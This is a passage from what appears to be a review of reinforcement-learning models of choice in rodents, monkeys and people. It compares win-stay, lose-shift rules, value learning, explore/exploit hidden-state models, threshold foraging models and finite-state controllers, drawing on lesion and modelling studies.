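Two wins in a row made the rats more likely to stay, as value learning predicts (t(48) = 10.2), but two losses in a row did not make them more likely to shift (t(32) = 2.2, one-sided p = 0.99). The researchers tested only for an increase, so a p-value this close to 1 means that the rats were, if anything, less likely to shift after two losses than after one.

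Gruber and Thapa conclude that a "choice reflex" makes rats shift after a loss and works alongside value learning. They also followed 17 rats from the start of training. In the second session, before the computer began to exploit patterns, these rats already shifted after a median of 86% of losses, and this rate did not change over 16 sessions. Staying after wins started below chance and became more common. But a later study of 68 rats, *Feeder Approach between Trials Is Increased by Uncertainty and Affects Subsequent Choices* (Gruber, Thapa and Randolph, 2018), found that the rate of staying after wins was stable across sessions and only 39.5% at the end of testing. It is therefore uncertain whether rats learn to stay in this task.

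In the 2018 study, trained rats also visited the other feeder between trials about a quarter of the time, although they were never rewarded for it. On the next trial, they tended to avoid whichever feeder they had visited last, even if that visit was between trials. Gruber and colleagues take this as further evidence of a reflex. But a value learner would do the same if it treated the extra visit as another missed reward.

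The additivity test has a more serious weakness, because the sequences it compares differ in their choices as well as their outcomes. A rat that has just stayed after a loss may be in a phase when it is less likely to switch after wins and losses alike. Suppose a rat responds only to the latest outcome but alternates between two phases of equal length. In a fast phase it stays after 40% of wins and shifts after 80% of losses, and in a slow phase it stays after 70% of wins and shifts after 50% of losses. If it wins half the time in both phases, the averages are as follows.

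| Sequence | Next choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Stay | 55% |
| Win, stay, win | Stay | 59% |
| Loss | Shift | 65% |
| Loss, stay, loss | Shift | 59% |

This rat shows the same pattern as the real ones, although earlier outcomes never directly affect its choices. Such phases are plausible, because the rats' pace changed during sessions and both win-stay and lose-shift varied with pace. A lasting habit of repeating choices would have a similar effect. A fairer test would compare shifting after loss-stay-loss with shifting after win-stay-loss, so that only the first outcome differs. Until someone makes this comparison, the fading over time is better evidence for a separate process than the additivity test is.

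### Damage that affects only one half

The *striatum* is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions and receives much of the brain's dopamine. In 2014, Ivan Skelin and colleagues reported that damage to its outer, sensorimotor part abolished lose-shift in rats. The result was surprising because researchers had mainly linked this region to habits that form slowly. *Choice reflexes in the rodent habit system*, a 2015 talk summary, reports that a modified Q-learning model fitted rats with this damage better than it fitted intact rats. This would be expected if the damage had removed a process that the model lacked. But the damaged rats also chose less randomly, which could improve the fit by itself.

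The same laboratory later repeated the result and tested other brain regions, including the *nucleus accumbens*, which is part of the lower striatum, and the *lateral habenula*, a small nucleus that can suppress dopamine neurons.

| Damaged region | Rats with damage | Shifting after losses | Staying after wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer striatum | 7 | Fell to chance at all intervals | No reduction | Gruber and colleagues |
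| Core of the nucleus accumbens | 7 | No reduction | Fell slightly | Gruber and colleagues |
| Lower outer striatum | 6 | 47%, against 69% in intact rats | No change | Thapa |
| Upper inner striatum | 5 | 61%, not significantly lower | No change | Thapa |
| Lateral habenula | 8 | No change | Fell | Thapa |

Thapa argues that the lower outer striatum was responsible for the original effect, because the earlier damage had probably spread there. Rats with damage only to the upper outer part moved too slowly for a fair comparison.

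In *Ongoing behavioral state information signaled in the lateral habenula guides choice flexibility* (Baker, Oh and colleagues, 2015), damage to the lateral habenula reduced win-stay rather than lose-shift, and more so in rats with more damage (a correlation of −0.58). This is the most surprising result because the paper describes a prominent theory that the region passes on signals about negative outcomes, so damage to it might be expected to reduce lose-shift. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, also reduced win-stay and left lose-shift unchanged.

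Thapa damaged the habenula in 27 rats but based this result on only the eight in which the damage was large enough and confined to the right place. An earlier analysis without this selection had found no effect on win-stay or lose-shift. Excluding rats with misplaced damage is reasonable, but a result that depends on this exclusion needs repeating in a new group. *Lateral Habenula Manipulation Influences the Use of Outcomes to Guide Probabilistic Choice*, a conference abstract, provides some independent support. It reports less win-stay when researchers stimulated the habenula just after a rat won a risky choice. Either reducing or increasing the habenula's normal activity may therefore weaken win-stay.

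If different parts of the brain control win-stay and lose-shift, a single WSLS score can hide which one has changed. Suppose a rat stays after half of its wins both before and after brain damage, but the damage reduces its shifting after losses from 69% to 47%. If wins and losses are equally common, its choices agree with WSLS about 60% of the time before the damage and 49% afterwards. Under a model with one noise parameter, the rat would appear to have stopped following the rule, although its response to wins had not changed. Estimating w and s separately avoids this mistake, but a good fit then no longer shows that the rat is following one strategy. Similarly, people under a memory load shifted more after losses but did not change what they did after wins.

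However, the effects of the damage do not rule out value learning. A value learner can have separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected, as in the asymmetric model fitted to the card game. Damage that lowered only one of these rates would also affect only win-stay or only lose-shift behavior.

### Value learners with two speeds

A value-learning model can also be adapted to reproduce the rats' average behaviour. With a learning rate of 1, opposite updating of the two feeders, a β of 0.43 and a bonus of −0.36 for the last choice, the model gives exactly the observed rates of 51.6% and 68.8%. The negative bonus biases the rat slightly against repeating its last choice. The model still does not track elapsed time, so it cannot reproduce the fading.

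Another approach adds separate terms for the last win and the last loss to an ordinary value model. Gruber and Thapa report that this had improved predictions of rats' choices in the same task. They don't regard lose-shift as a replacement for value learning, and they expect learned values to have more influence when one feeder is better than the other. In their task, the two feeders were equally good in the long run, so a slow learner had little to discover.

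In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which slow learning was useful. Eight mice chose between two ports. On each trial, one port had a 40% chance of receiving a water reward and the other had a 10% chance. A reward stayed at its port until the mouse collected it, so the poorer port was worth checking now and then. The better port could change every 50 to 150 trials.

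Iigaya and colleagues separated choices that mice made within 7 seconds of leaving a port from those made later. They fitted a model in which the influence of past rewards fades from trial to trial. In four ordinary mice, the time constant of this decay was 1.4 trials for choices after short intervals and 91 trials for choices after long ones. They describe the quick choices as a form of win-stay, lose-shift and the later ones as value learning, but caution against relying on the exact figures for the slow process.

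The quick choices did not strictly follow win-stay, lose-shift. The influence of past outcomes faded exponentially with a constant of 1.4 trials, so the outcome before last still had about half the weight of the latest. This fast process can also be written as a delta rule in which the values of both ports fade on every trial, combined with a record of past choices that usually favours switching. The mice could therefore have been using two value learners with memories of different lengths, rather than a switching rule and a value learner.

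In the final model, both processes learn on every trial, and the length of the pause determines which one makes the choice. When the researchers changed the fast model so that its memory faded by the second instead of by the trial, it fitted the data from ordinary mice much worse than the combined model did, by 218 points on a version of BIC.

Stimulating serotonin neurons provided evidence that the two processes are physically different. In the other four mice, the researchers used light to activate these neurons in the brainstem on selected trials. This increased the slow process's learning rate on those trials, however long the preceding interval, but the effect was visible only in later choices that followed a long pause. An earlier analysis that did not separate choices by interval had found no effect of the light on the mice's preferences. The light may have corrected a deficit rather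 than improved normal learning, because these mice learned more slowly than ordinary mice without it and at about the same rate with it.

It is less clear that time caused the change from one process to the other. Long pauses were most common near the end of a session, when the mice had probably drunk enough, so the slow process may take over when a mouse is less motivated. The longer barrier in the rat experiment lengthened the pauses without any sign of lower motivation. Using a longer barrier with mice could show whether time alone can change which process determines the choice.

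## Monkeys, mice and people when reward chances drift

In a *drifting bandit*, which most papers call a restless bandit, each option's chance of reward changes gradually and independently throughout the session. No option stays best for long, and the only way to find out a neglected option's current chance of reward is to try it.

In a common version, each option has a 10% chance on every trial of moving up or down by 10 percentage points. Ignoring the upper and lower limits, one option's reward chance typically changes by 10 points over 10 trials and by 32 points over 100 (these are standard deviations). The gap between two options typically changes by 32 points in 50 trials, so even a large lead can disappear several times in a session of 300. Old observations also become less informative. A formula in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* implies that someone who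 knew this drift rule should move their estimate for an unvisited option gradually back towards 50%, covering half the distance in about 140 trials.

### Explore and exploit as hidden states

In 2018 the neuroscientists Ebitz, Albarran and Moore published a study of two macaques in a bandit task whose reward chances drifted. The monkeys made 21,793 choices over 28 sessions by looking at one of three identical targets, while the researchers recorded neurons in the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps direct the gaze. Shourkeshti, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* (2025).

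To describe the choices, Ebitz and his colleagues used a hidden Markov model with one "explore" state and one "exploit" state for each option. In an exploit state, the chooser always picks that state's option. In the explore state, it picks each of the N options with probability 1/N. It cannot go straight from exploiting one option to exploiting another, but must explore for at least one trial in between. The version that later studies fit has two free parameters:

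P(explore next | exploring now) = a;

P(exploit the same option next | exploiting now) = b.

In the long run, the share of trials spent exploring is (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)). In the first experiment of *Foraging models*, where people chose between two options, the average a was 0.904 and the average b was 0.939. At these values, people would explore on 39% of trials, in bouts of about 10 trials, and exploit in bouts of about 16.

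Unlike a finite-state controller, this model takes no account of rewards. It infers the state from repetition alone. Suppose someone picks the same one of two options n times in a row, with exploration before and after. The two explanations have these probabilities:

exploring throughout: a^(n+1) × (1/2)^n;

exploiting for n trials: ((1 − a)/2) × b^(n−1) × (1 − b).

With the average values above, the second becomes larger once n reaches 8. The model therefore labels a run of seven identical choices as exploration and a run of eight as exploitation.

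The first argument for two kinds of state comes from the lengths of such runs. If a chooser switched with the same probability on every trial, run lengths would follow a single geometric distribution, in which runs become rarer by a constant factor with each extra trial. Chen, Knep and colleagues (2021), in *Sex differences in learning from exploration*, examined 24,836 runs by mice in a two-option drifting bandit. A mixture of two geometric distributions fitted the run lengths far better than a single one (log-likelihood −41,656 against −44,555). About 80% of runs belonged to a fast-switching group with an average length of 1.7 trials, and the rest averaged 6.8.

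The second argument comes from the monkeys' neurons. In the 2018 study, the state labels explained variation in prefrontal activity that an option's value, the history of rewards and the act of switching could not. During exploration, the neurons carried less orderly information about the choice. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019) describes this as a sudden disruption in how the population of neurons was organised. It also reports that the monkeys learned more from rewards during the disruption, an effect that inattention alone would not have.

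Changes in pupil size suggest that a gradual process may precede the sudden change. Shourkeshti and colleagues found that the monkeys' pupils widened over several trials before exploration began and started to shrink as soon as it did. The speed of their eye movements also differed between the states, but did not build up beforehand. The researchers propose that a slow process pushes the prefrontal cortex past a tipping point. If so, a discrete state and a continuous variable both contribute to the switch.

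Behaviour departs from the simple model in several ways. Random choice between two options produces runs that average two trials, but the fast-switching runs averaged 1.7 trials in mice and 1.29 in people. The mice switched after about 59% of these choices and the people after about 78%, so exploration involves more alternation than the model's explore state allows. Adding a third group of run lengths improved the fit, but by much less than adding the second. The mice also responded more strongly to outcomes in trials labelled as exploration, although the model treats choices in those trials as random.

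Chen and colleagues rejected a larger state model in which rewards could affect the moves between states. They report a lower log-likelihood for it than for the simple model (−1,430.5 against −1,424.0), but the larger model contains the simple one as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse. The search must have stopped before reaching the best fit, so the result is not evidence that rewards leave the states unaffected.

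### Habit and learning rate in mice

Chen and colleagues also fitted seven models to the choices of their 32 mice, half of them male, which each completed eight sessions of up to 300 trials. For both sexes, the best model by AIC combined a delta rule with a choice kernel, so a mouse's next choice depended on learned values and on its recent habits. This model predicted the choices significantly better than noisy WSLS, and better than value learning without a habit.

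The poor fit of WSLS in this comparison is less informative than it looks, because the version tested had only one noise parameter. This forces w and s to be equal, but the mice stayed after 75% of wins and shifted after only 52% of losses. A two-parameter version would match both rates. In the equivalent value model with a learning rate of 1, these rates correspond to a β of 0.59 and a bonus κ of 0.51 for the last choice. The tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome thus affected the mice nearly as much as the last outcome did, and a model that omitted it was bound to fit badly.

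Males and females earned equally many rewards, but the state model described them differently.

| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Trials labelled as exploration | 72.9% | 55.4% |
| Chance of continuing to explore | 92.1% | 83.1% |
| Chance of continuing to exploit | 83.5% | 79.7% |

Males did not start exploring significantly more often than females, but they took longer to stop. In the winning choice model, females had a higher learning rate (p = 0.02). The other three parameters, including the inverse temperature, did not differ significantly, so the evidence for a difference in learning rate is moderate. Chen and colleagues suggest that males may have explored for longer because they learned more slowly, but note that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone which caused the other.

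The same laboratory has since used the state model in other work with mice. Mueller, Giglio and colleagues (2025), in *Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off*, measured exactly where the same 32 mice had touched the screen. Successive touches on the same side were closer together during exploitation than during exploration. Mueller, Knep and colleagues (2026), in *16p11.2 duplication and NMDA receptor antagonism have distinct impacts on reward learning*, gave mice MK-801, a drug that blocks one type of receptor for the brain chemical glutamate. The drug made the mice less likely to stay with a rewarded option and less likely to choose the best one.

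### Comparing all options, or one with a threshold

A value learner with a softmax compares what all the options are worth. Ecologists usually assume something simpler of a foraging animal, which stays at a patch of food until the yield falls below some threshold and then leaves, whatever the other patches offer. *Foraging models* turns this idea into a rival to value learning. The chooser keeps a single value v, for staying with its current option, and updates it by the delta rule. Its chance of staying is

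P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v − ρ))).

Here ρ is the threshold. When the chooser leaves, it picks one of the other options at random and resets v to ρ, because it knows nothing about the new option.

With α = 0.3, β = 10 and ρ = 0.4, if v is 0.8 at option A and a reward fails to come, v drops to 0.56 and the threshold chooser stays with probability 0.83. This probability doesn't depend on option B, because the threshold chooser keeps no value for B. A value learner with the same β that also valued A at 0.56 would stay with probability 0.99 if it valued B at 0.1, but only 0.20 if it valued B at 0.7.

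If the chooser does move to B, v starts at 0.4. A win raises it to 0.58 and a loss lowers it to 0.28, so the chooser stays after a win with probability 0.86 and shifts after a loss with probability 0.77. It behaves much like a noisy win-stay, lose-shift rule when it first reaches a new option, but after a long run of wins a single loss seldom makes it switch.

With α = 1, the resemblance is exact:

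w = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − ρ))) and s = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × ρ)).

This is noisy WSLS with two parameters, and with ρ = 0.5 the two are equal.

The threshold model therefore combines features of value learning and simple switching rules. Like a value learner, it has a continuous memory that is updated by prediction errors, but this memory covers only the current option and lasts only until the chooser leaves it. However many options there are, the chooser decides only whether to stay or leave.

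### How the threshold model fared

In the first experiment, 258 people each made 300 choices between two decks of cards and earned two cents for every ace. The proportion of aces in each deck drifted independently. In the second experiment, with 95 people, the two decks' chances of an ace always added up to 1, so people could learn about both decks from an outcome at either one. The researchers expected this to encourage people to compare the decks.

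| Model | Parameters per person | AIC, independent decks | AIC, linked decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3 | 47,675 | 14,116.5 |
| Value learning | 2 | 49,840 | 14,746 |
| Noisy WSLS | 1 | 84,740 | – |

These totals exclude four people in the first experiment and one in the second who never switched. The leads look large because they add up over many choices. With independent decks, the typical probability of a choice was 0.739 under the threshold model and 0.726 under value learning. With linked decks, it was 0.786 and 0.775. The threshold model would also have a better BIC, calculated person by person, by about 1,230 points in the first experiment and 280 in the second.

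The second comparison was slightly unfair to value learning, because the model updated only the chosen deck and so could not use the link between the decks.

WSLS was at a greater disadvantage. Its single parameter again forced w and s to be equal, but people stayed after 93.3% of wins and shifted after 39.2% of losses. A two-parameter rule with these rates for everyone would have had a log-likelihood of about −32,000, compared with −42,116 for the version tested, and separate rates for each person would raise it further. The threshold model's log-likelihood was −23,075, but part of its lead over WSLS comes from comparing it with the weaker one-parameter version.

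Habit made a large difference here too. In the first experiment, a value learner with a choice kernel reached an AIC of 47,351, better than the plain threshold model. Once the threshold model had a comparable term for persistence, it fit slightly better again, with a median AIC per person of 168.64 against 168.85 for value learning. Most of the plain threshold model's advantage may therefore come from capturing people's tendency to repeat choices.

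Switching rates provide evidence that does not depend on these scores. People who compare options should switch most when the options are hard to tell apart, whereas people who use a threshold should switch most when the options are poor. Two decks that both pay 80% of the time are as hard to tell apart as two that both pay 20%, but people switched less in rich conditions than in poor ones. That counts against pure comparison, but it doesn't favor the threshold model over WSLS, because a WSLS chooser also leaves poor options more often.

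A third experiment, with three options and 270 people, tested which option people chose when they switched. A value learner should usually switch to the better of the two alternatives. Depending on the method of analysis, only 2.4% to 7.8% of people reliably preferred it, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. More people favoured the worse one. The researchers suggest that these people were looking for the option they had tried least recently, which would often be a poor one. This is the most direct evidence that people do not keep and compare a value for every option.

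When the researchers tuned simulated choosers to earn as much as possible, those that compared options earned more than those that used a threshold, so higher earnings don't explain why people used one. People may use a threshold because it requires remembering only one value. Consistent with this, the threshold model's lead in AIC grew from 347 with two options to 455 with three and 492 with four, in groups of 50 people. However, the researchers note that the two models may be easier to distinguish when there are more options.

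### Would a value learner get the same labels?

The "exploration" identified by the state model may be behavior that a noisy value learner would also produce. With β = 10 and two options of equal value, a value learner switches half the time, so its runs average two trials. When the values are 0.3 apart, it leaves the better option on 4.7% of trials, and its runs on that option average 21 trials. As the values drift together and apart, both short and long runs will appear without any hidden states.

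Chen and colleagues confirmed this by applying the state model to 10,000 simulated value learners, many of whose choices it labelled as exploration. Lowering β increased the amount of exploration it detected, as expected. Lowering the learning rate did too, because slow learners spend longer with values that are close together. The sex differences in exploration and learning rate could therefore be two descriptions of the same fact.

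*Foraging models* made the same check with choosers simulated from people's fitted parameters.

| | People | Simulated value learners | Simulated threshold choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing to explore | 90.4% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Chance of continuing to exploit | 93.9% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Long-run share of exploration | 39.2% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Average length of long runs (trials) | 15.0 | 12.2 | 15.1 |

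The simulated value learners showed the same two groups of run lengths as people and nearly the same share of exploration. Finding two states in someone's choices is therefore not evidence that two mental states produced them. The value learners differed from people in how long each state lasted, and the threshold model reproduces people's durations better. But these value learners had no choice kernel, which would also have lengthened their runs.

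Evidence that the states are real has to come from measurements other than choices. If "exploration" were only a name for values that lie close together, the gap between the values should predict neural activity and response times at least as well as the state labels do. Shourkeshti and colleagues compared the state labels with those from an older method, which fits a value model and counts any choice of a lower-valued option as exploratory. The state labels better predicted both the monkeys' response times and the disorder in their neurons' activity. In mice, the state labels explained 30% of the variation in response time, compared with 12% for the older labels.

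This result is useful, but it compares one yes-or-no label with another. A harder test would use the continuous gap between values, taken from a value model that includes habit. Repetition could also explain the finding about mice's touches, because exploitation consists of long runs on one side and a movement may become more exact as it is repeated. Ebitz is an author of all these studies, from the monkeys to the card decks, so tests by other groups would add more than further use of the same method.

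### Leaning on simple rules when unsure

People may also rely on simple rules more on some trials than on others. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, published in *eLife*, tested whether they do so more when uncertain. The rewards in this task varied in amount, from 1 to 100 points. Each option's average was 30, 50 or 70 and jumped to another level about once every 24 trials instead of drifting gradually.

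People usually choose the better option more often and so know more about it, which makes value and uncertainty hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers alternated eight free choices with four in which they dictated the option. They then calculated what an ideal learner would believe about each option after seeing the same outcomes. For example, if the learner gave the three reward levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected reward would be 60 points and the uncertainty would be 0.4, the chance that the most likely level is wrong.

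The analysis predicted whether each of 56 people would repeat their last choice, using the difference in expected reward, a general bias towards repetition, the last prediction error and the uncertainty about both options. Expected reward and the repetition bias mattered most. Removing expected reward lowered the average predicted probability of held-out choices by 7.3 percentage points, removing the repetition bias lowered it by 5.7, and removing the prediction error lowered it by 0.5.

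When people knew less about the options overall, they repeated their choices slightly more. The last prediction error also influenced them more, making them more likely to stay after a pleasant surprise and switch after a disappointment. The same happened when they were especially unsure about the option they had not just chosen. These effects were consistent but small. Letting the prediction error's influence vary with uncertainty improved the model's accuracy on held-out choices by only 0.17 percentage points.

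The researchers call this response to the last outcome win-stay, lose-shift, but they count a reward as a win only if it exceeds a learned expectation, so a chooser who kept no values could not follow the rule. They also accept that the effect might come from people discounting old rewards more heavily than the ideal learner does. In that case, people would be learning quickly and would need no separate rule for wins and losses.

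## Mice when the better of two ports reverses

In a reversal task, unlike in a drifting bandit, an outcome at one option is also evidence about the other. An animal could therefore choose by estimating how likely it is that the options have swapped, which neuroscientists call *hidden-state inference*. This is a third account of choice, alongside switching rules and learning what each option is worth.

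Beron, Neufeld and colleagues studied mice in such a task in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (2022). Nicoletti and Celani reanalysed their data and describe the set-up in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026). One port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and after each trial there was a 2% chance that the ports swapped these probabilities. Strict WSLS would do fairly well here, choosing the better port on 79% of trials and earning water on 67%, compared with 80% for a mouse that always knew which port was better.

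Some neuroscientists have assumed that mice use this rule. *A hypothalamus-habenula circuit controls aversion* (2019) calls "win-stay, lose-switch" the known strategy of mice in a similar task. But it explains the strategy as switching when outcomes fall short of expectations, which a true win-stay, lose-shift chooser does not have.

### Do mice count their misses?

In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained five mice on a version of the task in which the better port gave a reward on 75% of visits and the other never did. The ports swapped roles after every 7 to 23 rewards, and the mice took about two and a half trials to switch. After two visits in a row to the same port, a mouse was less likely to stay if only the first had been rewarded than if both had, and less likely still if neither had.

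Comparing shifts after a reward and then a miss with shifts after two misses is the fair test that Gruber and Thapa's rat study lacked. Differences between mice, or between phases of a session, would make shifting rarer after two misses, but these mice shifted more, so they must have remembered more than the last outcome. The rats did not shift more after a second loss, but they had less reason to count losses because their two feeders were equally good.

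*Dopamine and glutamate regulate striatal acetylcholine in decision-making* (Chantranupong, Beron and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in a later two-port experiment from Beron's laboratory. After a reversal, several misses in a row briefly made the mice more likely to switch, which helped them find the port that was now better.

### What a miss should mean

A mouse that knew the odds in the 80/20 task could calculate how likely it is that the right-hand port is the better one. A reward there is four times as likely if it is (0.8 against 0.2), so each reward multiplies the odds by 4 and each miss divides them by 4. If b is the resulting probability, the chance that the port will still be, or will have become, the better one on the next trial is

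new b = 0.98 × b + 0.02 × (1 − b).

After a long run of rewards on the right, this probability settles at 0.97. One miss lowers it to 0.89, a second to 0.65 and a third to 0.33, so an ideal chooser switches after the third miss. But if the mouse began with no idea which port was better and has won only once on the right, a single miss lowers the probability to 0.48, and the mouse should switch. A mouse that infers which port is better therefore acts like a WSLS chooser when it has little evidence and tolerates more misses as the evidence grows.

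According to Qü and colleagues, Beron and colleagues found that a purely Bayesian model could overestimate how often mice switched, and that it did not capture their tendency to repeat choices.

### Two models that are the same

Beron and colleagues also developed a *recursively formulated logistic regression*, which sums up the past in a single number, E, for how strongly the evidence favours the right-hand port. Let c be 1 for a choice of the right and −1 for the left, and let r be 1 for a reward and 0 for a miss. In the form that Qü and colleagues give, with the letters changed to match earlier formulas,

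new E = m × E + g × c × r, and

P(right next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + κ × c))).

Here m is the fraction of the old evidence that carries over, g is the weight of a reward, and κ is a bonus for repeating the last choice. An unrewarded choice adds no evidence, so the old evidence only fades.

This looks unlike value learning, but it is identical to one kind of it. In a value learner with *forgetting*, which *Distributed processing for value-based choice by prelimbic circuits* (2023) fitted to mice in a reversal task, the chosen port's value follows the delta rule and the other port's value shrinks towards zero. Suppose that learning and forgetting have the same rate, α. After a choice of the right-hand port,

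new V(right) = (1 − α) × V(right) + α × r, and

new V(left) = (1 − α) × V(left).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new gap between the values, D:

new D = (1 − α) × D + α × r.

After a choice of the left-hand port, the last term becomes −α × r, so in both cases

new D = (1 − α) × D + α × c × r.

The softmax multiplies the gap by β. Writing E for β × D turns the formula into the regression, with m = 1 − α and g = αβ, and adding the bonus κ to the softmax completes the match. Choice data therefore cannot distinguish the two models. With equal rates, this value learner also has the same form as the decay rule that did well in the Iowa gambling task. If forgetting and learning have different rates, the current value gap alone is not enough to determine the next one, and the models are no longer equivalent.

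Inference remains a different model. The table compares it with the regression after a long run of rewards on the right, with example values of α = 0.5, β = 4 and κ = 0.5.

| Misses in a row | Inference: chance that the right is still better | Regression: chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

The regression's chance of staying never falls below 0.62, however many misses follow, because E fades to zero and leaves only the bonus for the last choice. A chooser that follows the regression therefore leaves a bad port only by chance, whereas an inferring chooser comes to prefer the other port.

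Perseveration can hide this difference. When neither port is strongly favoured, the log odds L that the right is better follow approximately

new L = 0.96 × L + 1.33 × c × (2r − 1),

where the last bracket is 1 for a reward and −1 for a miss. Since c × (2r − 1) equals 2cr − c, this is the same as

new L = 0.96 × L + 2.66 × c × r − 1.33 × c.

The final term is a fading record of past choices that pushes the mouse away from the side it has been choosing. An equally strong habit of repeating past choices, fading at the same rate, would cancel this term, leaving the regression. A mouse that infers which port is better and has such a habit would therefore choose almost like a mouse that learns only from its rewards. The approximation fails when one port is strongly favoured, so the best place to look for a difference is in long runs of rewards or misses.

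### A controller with four states

Nicoletti and Celani described the same mice without values, beliefs or any model of the task. Their finite-state controller consists of three sets of probabilities:

- the probability of starting in each internal state;
- the probability of each choice, given the current state;
- the probability of moving to each state, given the current state, the choice and its outcome.

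Noisy WSLS is a controller with two states, one that always chooses left and one that always chooses right. The parameters w and s set the probabilities of switching between them.

The controller's states are hidden, so the likelihood has to include every path it could have taken through them. The probability of each path is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probabilities of all the choices and moves along it, and the likelihood is the sum over all paths. The search for the best parameters can get stuck before finding them, as it can for value models. Nicoletti and Celani therefore started many controllers with random parameters and moved each one towards the best parameters it or its neighbours had found.

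The controllers were fitted to 126 sequences of choices from Beron and colleagues' experiment and tested on another 33. The fit to the held-out sequences improved markedly from two states to four and then levelled off. With four states, the controller accurately reproduced how often mice chose the better port before and after a reversal, and how often they switched. Controllers with two or three states still captured roughly how long the mice took to change sides.

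The four states form a line. The two end states are committed states, one for each port, in which the mouse nearly always chooses that port. In the two middle states, the mouse leans towards one port but sometimes tries the other. Rewards move the controller towards the ends of the line, and misses move it towards the middle. When Nicoletti and Celani simulated reversals, the middle states became most active just after a reversal, so they act as reversal detectors. The three-state controller has one middle state, in which the mouse chooses almost at random.

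A four-state controller fitted better than a two-state one, which includes noisy WSLS as a special case. This is evidence against noisy WSLS, but not against switching rules in general. A strict rule of leaving after two misses in a row also needs four states, two for each port, to record whether the last visit there was a miss. The fitted four-state controller resembles a noisy version of that rule, except that a mouse arriving at the other port is not yet committed to it.

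Even controllers with few states have many more parameters than the regression, which has three. By Nicoletti and Celani's formula, controllers with two, three and four states have 22, 45 and 76 parameters, of which 11, 29 and 55 are free because probabilities must add up to 1. Testing on held-out sequences guards against overfitting, but the researchers also used those sequences to choose the best of several fitting attempts. They also fitted all the sequences together, so some of the extra states may capture differences between mice.

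Their main comparison was with hidden Markov models, which did worse. In the simplest of these, as in the explore/exploit model, rewards don't affect the moves between states. Other versions let the outcome affect the next choice, the next state or both, but none let the next state depend on the choice itself. This matters most in the middle states, where a mouse may try either port, because water should then commit it to the port it just chose. The comparison shows that a model needs to combine choices with outcomes. The regression and the value learner with forgetting also do this, so the comparison doesn't show whether the controller is better than they are.

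### When a jump looks like an average

Nicoletti and Celani used the same method to model rats in a listening task with a small controller. Each rat heard random clicks from the left and right for up to a second, then earned water by going to the side with more clicks. They fitted the controller to half of about 4,500 trials from three rats. Its simplest useful version had two listening states, one favouring each side, and two states for making the choice. When the controller was in one listening state, a click from the opposite side switched it to the other listening state with a probability of about 0.21.

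The averaging argument for groups of jumpers then applies, so the controller's chance of going right is an exponentially weighted average of the clicks, as a delta rule would give. Adding a fifth state between the two listening states improved the fit by making the controller slower to change sides when later clicks contradicted the early ones. The five-state controller's predictions matched those of a *leaky competing accumulator*, a model with two running totals that fade over time and suppress each other.

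Each of these trials ends in a single choice, so the jumps between states can't be observed. A rat that jumps between two states would produce exactly the same data as a rat that keeps a running average and goes right with the matching probability. A good fit for a controller therefore doesn't prove that the animal's memory has discrete states. Nicoletti and Celani suggest that a line of states may represent a continuous quantity in the brain.

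In the reversal task, the order of a mouse's choices could reveal the difference, but habit also makes successive choices alike.

### How strong is the habit?

In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that habit can influence mice's choices more than reward does. Ten mice turned a wheel left or right, with one direction rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. After the first block of a session, the better direction changed only every 125 to 175 trials. The mice took 11.3 trials after a reversal to choose the new better direction half the time, while an ideal observer took 2.2. The mice earned rewards on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for the ideal observer.

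The researchers compared 13 models on held-out trials. Five did best and could not be told apart:

- a model with separate terms for perseveration and reward;
- value learning with forgetting;
- an ideal observer with perseveration;
- two other Bayesian models with perseveration, one designed for reversals in general and one for drifting reward chances.

All five models also reproduced the mice's behaviour when simulated making their own choices, and the other eight did not. The tie is less surprising given the algebra above, which shows that perseveration can make a chooser that relies on inference behave like a value learner.

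The simplest of the five adds two running averages to get the log odds of turning right. One, P, tracks the choices themselves. The other, R, tracks which side the outcomes favour, so a rewarded right turn and an unrewarded left turn both push it to the right:

new P = P + α_P × (λ_P × c − P), and

new R = R + α_R × (λ_R × c × f − R),

where f is 1 after a reward and −1 after a miss. If the two averages have the same learning rate and the same strength, λ, the contributions of a miss cancel and the model reduces to learning from rewards alone.

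In the mice, habit was on average 3.67 times as strong as reward-seeking and had a somewhat lower learning rate. At these average ratios, an unrewarded turn still adds about half as much as a rewarded one to the odds of turning the same way again. The effects of earlier turns fade at the same time, so the mouse can still become less likely to repeat the turn.

Simulations showed that habit increased the mice's earnings, given how weakly they responded to rewards, though they would have earned even more by giving more weight to rewards and averaging them over more trials. Mice also responded faster after a run of choices to one side, while the strength of R had no detectable effect on their speed.

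Brain recordings and silencing experiments partly separated the influences of perseveration and reward. Before the choice, activity related to perseveration was largely confined to the front of the secondary motor cortex. Silencing that region during the choice weakened both perseveration and reward-guided choice. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex after the outcome on several consecutive trials slowed learning from rewards.

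Qü and colleagues' mice followed reversals much faster than these mice did. Frequent reversals may discourage habit, but one task required turning a wheel and the other walking to a port, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reversal frequency from the effect of the action.

### Several strategies in one session

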